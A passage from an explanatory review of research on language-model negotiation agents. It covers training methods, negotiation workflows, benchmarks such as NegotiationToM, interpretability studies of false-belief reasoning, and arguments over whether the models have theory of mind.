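
In one experiment, the model had to write down what its counterpart wanted, choose its own move and predict the counterpart's response. Before any training, it got the counterpart's private preferences exactly right 61.8% of the time but correctly predicted the counterpart's next move only about 54% of the time. The paper doesn't break down these figures by game.

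The researchers then compared several ways of improving the model's results. They first told it to write out the extra steps, without any training. They also trained it on examples by GPT-5.2, which contained either moves alone or moves with the inferences and predictions behind them. The table shows the average outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained models had practised on the same game they were tested on.

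| Game | Untrained | Prompted to write the steps | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Second-hand goods | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job offer | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Prompting made the model worse in every game and cut its score in the job negotiation by more than half. Training on the full examples helped in every game. But more than half of its advantage over training on moves alone came from second-hand goods, where price is the only issue. The advantage in Deal or No Deal was 0.016, which could be noise.

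Training raised the accuracy of next-move predictions by about 30 percentage points. Accuracy in inferring the counterpart's preferences improved much less, to between 63 and 71% depending on the game used for training. Trained models that predicted moves better also got better deals, but how accurately they inferred preferences had little relation to how good their deals were.

The researchers take this to mean that predicting a counterpart's moves matters more in negotiation than knowing its preferences. This is plausible, because an agent choosing between two demands needs to know which one the counterpart will accept, but the evidence is thin. Preference accuracy hardly varied between the trained models, so any correlation with negotiation results would be hard to detect. The link between prediction and results might also run the other way, if agents that make clear, sensible offers get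 more predictable replies. And good prediction partly depends on knowing preferences. A better test would train one model only to infer preferences and another only to predict moves.

### When only one side uses the workflow

In the 2024 study, Hua and colleagues also ran games in which two agents used the same model but only one followed the negotiation workflow. The agent without the workflow scored more points in all six pairings (three models, with the workflow given to Alice or to Bob), even though the other agent had explicit beliefs about its counterpart.

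The researchers blame the workflow's rule of proposing only divisions that could be fair, which a counterpart without the workflow doesn't follow. When both sides used the workflow, 98% of Sonnet's games ended in an envy-free division, but when only one side did, this fell to 59%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 100% to 36% or 52%, depending on which agent had the workflow.

Good estimates don't protect an agent that follows such a rule, because it uses them to work out more precisely how much to leave for the other side, much as Erin used her knowledge to work out which gift the employer would like best. The researchers didn't score beliefs in these games, so the workflow agents may also have estimated less accurately than when both sides used the workflow.

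An agent can score less than its counterpart without being worse off for using the workflow. The values in these games happened to favour Bob, so the next table averages each agent's points over the two seats.

| Model | Neither uses it | Only this agent uses it | Only the counterpart uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.56 | 5.29 | 6.48 | 6.05 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 3.90 | 5.97 | 6.09 |
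| Claude 3 Opus | 2.85 | 4.83 | 5.20 | 6.16 |

An Opus agent did better with the workflow whether or not its counterpart used it. Against a counterpart without it, the workflow raised Opus's score by about two points, though the counterpart still scored higher. GPT-4o also gained from the workflow, but only slightly.

Sonnet did worse with the workflow in both cases, although two Sonnet agents that both used it did better than two that didn't. Hua and colleagues call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate but both lose if neither cooperates. Their argument relies on a score of 5.07 for Bob when only he uses the workflow, which looks like a misprint because their main results give 5.70. If 5.70 is correct, Bob does slightly better by keeping the workflow when Alice drops it. The scores averaged over both roles still fit a Prisoner's Dilemma, but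 the differences are less than half a point and come from only 44 games per pairing.

Sonnet already negotiated well without the workflow, so it had the least to gain from the structure, and the fairness rule could worsen its results the most. Opus often failed to reach any deal without the workflow, so even a modest share of a deal was a big improvement.

### Why correct beliefs bring so little

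One explanation is that developers train language models to be agreeable. An assistant should be open, helpful and quick to accommodate, which are poor habits in a negotiator. The best evidence comes from another part of the SocialRL work, where the researchers trained the small model by rewarding it only for the final outcome. Before this training, when the model played the buyer in the second-hand goods game, it revealed its target price in 53% of its messages and opened below that target in only 3% of games. After training, it opened below the target in 78% of games.

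In one of these games, the seller was asking $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, turned down an offer of $250 and paid $190. It could do this without a better estimate of the seller's valuation, by no longer revealing what it was willing to pay and by rejecting a high offer.

In the camping game, training the model to imitate example negotiations increased the share of games in which it conceded too much from 17% to 29%. Rewarding outcomes reduced the share to 14%. This suggests that a model can learn from examples to concede too much, and that rewarding outcomes can correct the habit.

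Agreeableness doesn't fully explain the results of the car negotiations, because it should have affected both roles, yet Qwen's buyers held back what they thought the sellers wanted. Some of the accommodating behaviour may also have come from the prompts, which included the statement that "making a deal is important" and, in the final round, an instruction to accept anything better than walking away.

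The cause could instead be weak planning over several turns. The colliding trade packages and the small model's difficulty predicting responses both fit this explanation. If agreeableness were the only cause, a template that forced agents to demand something with each concession should have helped more than it did. The SocialRL results don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a reward for the final outcome can teach a model both to hold firm and to plan ahead.

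It is also possible that the models' estimates were already good enough for better ones to make little difference. That would fit the small division games, where a rough estimate is often enough, and the TERMS-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.7. But it doesn't fit the car negotiations, where the lists made deals noticeably more efficient, evidently by giving the agents useful information they hadn't worked out themselves.

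The lists also ranked the buyer's wishes without showing how bad a deal the buyer would accept, which may be the information a selfish negotiator needs most. A seller who knows that the buyer wants a sedan can offer one, but still has to guess how much extra to charge. In TERMS-Bench, too, the walk-away price was the only hidden trait that GPT-5 gained much from learning.

Agreeableness probably matters most for small and older models, because changing the reward removed so much of the problem. The newest models may be different. Shah and colleagues' finding that better models didn't negotiate better no longer holds in general. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 across the six games in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 also captured 98.5% of the available surplus as the buyer in one of the two price games.

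GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4.1 was much smaller in some games that depend on trading one issue for another. GPT-5.5 scored 0.665 in Deal or No Deal and 0.590 in the job negotiation, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.653 and 0.588. These results suggest that models have learned to hold out for a good price faster than they have learned to trade, although those games may leave less room for improvement, and GPT-5.5 did have a clear lead in dividing camping supplies.

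### When a better estimate does pay

Conventional negotiating programs benefit more reliably than language models do from knowing what their counterpart wants. The survey by Baarslag and colleagues covers the many ways designers have used this knowledge. The designer decides in advance how the program will use its estimate of the counterpart's preferences. Under a common rule, the program sets a target for its own score and then, among the deals that meet it, proposes the one that seems best for the counterpart.

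Suppose Erin follows this rule and her target has come down to 30 points. She can meet it by getting her way on both issues, on salary alone or on holidays alone. If she knows the employer's priorities, she can see that these three deals are worth 0, 70 and 30 points to the employer, so she proposes salary alone and each side gets 70. If she wrongly assumes the employer's priorities match her own, she will think holidays alone is best for the employer and propose that, and each side will get only 30.

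With this rule, a correct estimate is enough for Erin to find the trade, and she cannot concede so much that she falls below her target. The rule doesn't tell her how high to set the target, which limits its benefit, and even perfect knowledge of what the other side wants added little in the 2013 experiments by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues.

A low average error doesn't guarantee good deals either, as the sports-park negotiations showed.

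There is some evidence that language models also do better when they have to reason about the counterpart in a form they can act on. Oh and colleagues had buyers score their own plans during a negotiation with a formula that includes the seller's cost. The buyers didn't know that cost, so they had to estimate it and revise the estimate. In one negotiation, the buyer first assumed a cost of $300. When the seller came down by only $50, the buyer took this as firmness and raised its estimate to $350.

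The researchers' overall score combines the buyer's savings with how well the product matches what the buyer wanted. When the models bargained over a single product, the score rose with the feedback for all five, from 1.120 to 1.606 for GPT-4o but only from 1.708 to 1.760 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers don't report how accurate the cost estimates were, and buyers also received feedback on how good their plans were by the same measure used to judge them. GPT-4o's deal rate also rose by about 19%, so part of its improvement may have come from reaching deals more often.

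A designer could also let a language model estimate the counterpart's priorities and leave the offers to a fixed rule. The *GENEGO* agent works partly this way and outscored an agent that relied on a single prompt. One could test how much of that gain comes from the estimates by feeding the agent wrong priorities while keeping its concession rule.

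## Whether these estimates show theory of mind

A model that correctly reports that an employer cares most about holidays seems to have some theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others want, know or believe and to respond accordingly. Whether it does depends on how it reached the answer and what it does next. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The model answers questions about the employer's mind correctly.
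- Something inside the model represents what the employer wants and produces those answers.
- The model relies on that representation when it decides what to offer.

A model could answer correctly just by repeating the employer's last remark. It could also represent the employer's wishes accurately but ignore them when it bargains.

Beliefs about other minds also come in levels. Erin's belief that her second employer cares most about holidays is first-order, and her belief about what the employer thinks she wants is second-order. If she realises that the employer wrongly thinks she cares most about holidays, she can present giving them up as a sacrifice and ask for her full salary in return.

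The case for crediting language models with theory of mind in negotiation has four premises:

1. Models recover hidden preferences more often than chance.
2. Arithmetic, open disclosure and projection do not explain this success.
3. The models' estimates guide their behaviour.
4. Anything that meets these conditions deserves the name.

### Recovering hidden preferences

Experiments on this premise compare a model's answers with preferences the researchers know. In *Mind or Message?*, for example, the reader named the right top priority much more often than it would have by guessing.

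*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between people instead of simulated ones. The test has about 13,800 questions on 395 dialogues in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. As each dialogue unfolds, a model has to rank what each camper wants (desire), rank what each thinks the other wants (belief), and pick the purposes behind each remark from a list of nine (intention). Sometimes the right answer is that the campers haven't revealed their preferences yet. The table shows results for the two strongest models, prompted to think step by step, and for three graduate students.

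| Score | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires ranked correctly | 63% | 50% | 91% |
| Beliefs ranked correctly | 58% | 41% | 91% |
| Intentions (F1 score, out of 100) | 35 | 40 | 84 |
| All three correct at the same point | 3% | 4% | 44% |
| Desires correct throughout a dialogue | 18% | 6% | 75% |

These models are several generations old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. The later scores are for small models. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) report that Llama 3 8B ranked desires correctly in 40 to 45% of cases and beliefs in 20 to 27%, but they scored each camper separately and used their own selection of dialogues.

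Another weakness of the test is that it scores every model against what annotators thought each camper had revealed so far, which isn't always what the camper wanted. In the dialogue that Chan and colleagues print, one camper asks for food and firewood, then settles for less food while still demanding all the firewood. The annotators change that camper's order from food first to firewood first, although each camper's priorities are assigned before the conversation starts and stay fixed. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with the annotators, who may be wrong about the camper's private valuation.

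A model can answer the belief questions correctly without considering anyone's beliefs, because in the same dialogue the correct answer about what one camper believes is always identical to the correct answer about what the other wants. The students' scores on the two kinds of question were also identical to two decimal places, which suggests that this overlap is typical.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-4 ranked desires correctly 63% of the time when the researchers asked about all three items in a single question, but only 40% when they asked about each item separately and 20% when they asked for a ranking. In some cases it named the most and least important items correctly, then answered that there was no information about the middle one, although only one item was left. This error is a failure of simple deduction and reveals little about how well GPT-4 understood the camper.

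None of this undermines the first premise, because models also beat chance in studies that score them against assigned values. But the premise is only that models learn something about their counterparts. They can still miss a lot, as their errors in TERMS-Bench and the sports-park negotiations show.

### Simpler explanations

Arithmetic in small games, open disclosure and projection can each produce right answers, but some studies exclude one or more of these shortcuts. The reader in *Mind or Message?* did far better than chance even when its own priorities opposed the other party's, so projection can't be the whole explanation. Kuru and colleagues came closest to excluding all three. Their models ranked deals fairly well even though they saw only a list of offers, so nobody could state a preference, and had no stake of their own to project.

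A sceptic can answer that a rule that counts repeated demands ranked the deals slightly better on average than the models did, without representing what anyone wants. The prompt had also explained how to read the offers. So ordinary pattern-finding might explain the models' success, even though the shortcuts don't.

It is also debatable whether a model takes a shortcut when it relies on what a counterpart openly discloses. People learn most about each other's wishes by being told, and understanding a remark such as "I have several people coming, so I need a bigger fire" takes more than copying a word. Judging whether to believe the remark is harder. The most informative experiment would use counterparts who have a reason to mislead, and test whether a model discounts their claims by the right amount.

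Psychologists face the same problem with the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to set aside where the marble really is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study by Kosinski (2024) that used 40 new tasks of this kind so that models could not have memorised them. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

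Ullman (2023) found that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail theory-of-mind tests it had passed. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would now expect popcorn, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

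GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but some later models had similar trouble. Sclar and colleagues (2025) searched for stories that are especially difficult for models, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 answered 84% of belief questions about a set of conversations correctly in Chinese but only 76% in English. They also checked whether GPT-4o and R1 had memorised the tests. The models' output matched an older false-belief test in as many as 36 of 100 trials but never matched NegotiationToM. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), even strong models lag behind people in a role-play test, particularly on false beliefs.

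Failing altered stories doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, because adults sometimes fail them too. Whether a model answers correctly doesn't by itself show how it reached the answer.

### Looking inside the model

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of two open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They wrote pairs of stories that differ in one respect, such as whether Alice is looking when an object moves. They focused on attention heads, components that pass information between words. They ran the model on both stories, copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, and measured how far this pushed the model towards a different answer.

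The researchers found that a group of attention heads in the middle layers signals whether Alice's belief still matches the world, and a group in later layers uses that signal to retrieve either the object's old location or its new one. When they removed the signal from a false-belief story, the later heads attended more to the object's current location than to the place where Alice had last seen it.

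The researchers first replaced Alice's belief with an old photograph of the scene, and then with a line of Python code in which one variable either keeps its original value or changes along with another. Largely the same heads were responsible in all three cases. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in the code. Signals taken from the photograph stories shifted the answers to belief questions slightly more than signals from the belief stories did, though transfer in the other direction was weaker.

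This is good evidence that the model has a working representation and isn't just repeating familiar stories. However, much of the mechanism isn't specific to minds. The model seems to process a person's false belief much as it processes an outdated photograph. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

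Their stories are about where someone thinks an object is, whereas a negotiator has to represent what someone wants. Li and colleagues looked for such a representation in a model reading the camping dialogues. They took the model's internal activity at one layer, inserted it into a second copy of the model, and asked the copy what each camper wanted. The copy was about as accurate as the original model when the activity came from one of the first few layers, but its accuracy fell below 10% when the activity came from the 24th layer.

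The early layers that Li and colleagues tested probably still contained most of the dialogue, and the second copy of the model could work out the answer from that. This is a simpler explanation of their results than their conclusion that models represent mental states in those layers. Activity from the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text, gave 37% accuracy for one camper's desires in Llama 3, compared with 40% for the unmodified model. Swapping parts between runs, as Sahin and colleagues did, is a better test because it shows which parts produce the answer.

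### From answers to actions

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind leave out the part that matters. They call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret:

regret = Σ (points from the best possible play − points actually earned)

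where the sum covers every round. In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 point per round.

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round. Even when it correctly predicted rock, it chose its own move almost at random. Acting on its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. The newer Llama 3 70B did better, but even when the researchers gave it the partner's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, about three times that of a simple program that had to learn the partner's habit on its own.

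A distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, so it was winning nearly every round, but when asked to predict the partner's move, it was right only 64% of the time. If we had judged the models only by their answers to questions about the partner, we would have underestimated this one and overestimated Llama 2. We usually assume that people's predictions and actions come from the same reasoning, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models.

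This is a serious objection to the third premise, and the car negotiations seem to support it, since sellers gained nothing from knowing what buyers wanted. But those sellers did use the information in ways that benefited the buyers. Regret counts only an agent's own points, so a person who understood a friend's wishes and generously gave way to them would also do badly on it. The sellers may have been poor bargainers who understood the buyers well enough to please them.

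The rock, paper, scissors results are also dated. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that frontier LLMs maintain highly sophisticated models of the other player in similar repeated games. A negotiation over ten terms is much harder, and an LLM that fails to profit there from what it knows about its counterpart may be weak at planning.

The most direct way to test this premise is to change a model's estimate and see whether its offers change to match. Li and colleagues ran part of this test. They trained the early layers of two small models so that a second copy of each model could decode the campers' desires, beliefs and intentions from those layers more accurately. The models then wrote the next message in 100 dialogues. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters' scores for strategy rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for Llama 3 and from 0.45 to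 0.68 for Qwen2.5.

This suggests that better estimates can improve what a model says. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama 3's score to 0.56, so most of its gain may have come from practice with negotiation dialogues. The raters also judged single messages, not finished deals. A more revealing test would be to give a model a false estimate, such as that a camper who wants water wants firewood. If the model then offered firewood, that would show the estimate was guiding its behaviour.

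### What deserves the name

The last premise is the hardest to test because it is partly about how to use a word. It also seems too broad, because it would cover two programs that few people would say understood anyone. Hindriks and Tykhonov's 2008 program inferred its counterpart's preferences from offers and used them to find better deals, so it met the first three conditions. The simple program in Riemer and colleagues' experiment only counted its partner's past moves, yet it predicted the partner's behavior better than any of the language models in that first test and had far lower regret.

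Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence. They define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require an agent to have an explicit model of another mind. Their definition is sensible for studying whether an assistant will adapt to its users, but less satisfying for studying whether it grasps that they have wishes of their own.

One could also require theory of mind to work across different situations. People use the same understanding to haggle over a car, comfort a friend or keep a secret, while the 2008 program needs a designer to list the issues in advance. Language models are much closer to people in this respect, since one model can discuss the wishes of a camper, an employer or a mayor without special preparation.

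Training experiments are less encouraging. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that training a small model on one kind of negotiation mostly helped it in games with a similar structure. Practice haggling over second-hand goods raised its score in another price game from 0.17 to 0.49 but slightly lowered its score in the job negotiation, from 0.48 to 0.45. If the model had become better at understanding counterparts in general, it should have improved in more of the games. However, the training rewarded good deals, so the model may mainly have learned tactics such as opening low, which are useless in some other games.

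On a deflationary interpretation, models are very good at working out what a text implies, including what people want. This explains why they are sensitive to the wording of questions and why they process beliefs with some of the same machinery they use for photographs and code. It also fits the second-order result in *Mind or Message?*, where the reader predicted the other side's stated beliefs better than it recovered the preferences behind them. It is harder to reconcile with models that adapt well to a partner they describe badly, because their skill evidently doesn't depend on describing the partner correctly.

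A more generous reading is that models do represent other parties' wishes, but unreliably. On this view, a general-purpose mechanism counts as theory of mind if it tracks what Alice believes and makes the right prediction about her. Defenders of this reading have to explain why a model would correctly identify which of three items a counterpart values most and least but fail to rank the remaining one in the middle, or would predict that an opponent will play rock and then fail to play paper. They can say that these are failures of deduction and planning, which can also occur in someone who is able to infer what others want.

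Human negotiators make similar mistakes, which gives some support to the generous reading. They project their own priorities onto their counterparts, and some accept a worse deal even though they know that both sides want the same thing. Nobody concludes from this that people lack theory of mind, so the same mistakes can't be enough to show that models lack it. But we have plenty of other evidence that people have theory of mind. An adult playing rock-paper-scissors who correctly predicted an opponent's rock a hundred times would also soon start playing paper. Llama 2's failure to do so is therefore better evidence for the deflationary reading than any amount of projection, though Llama 2 is a model from 2023.
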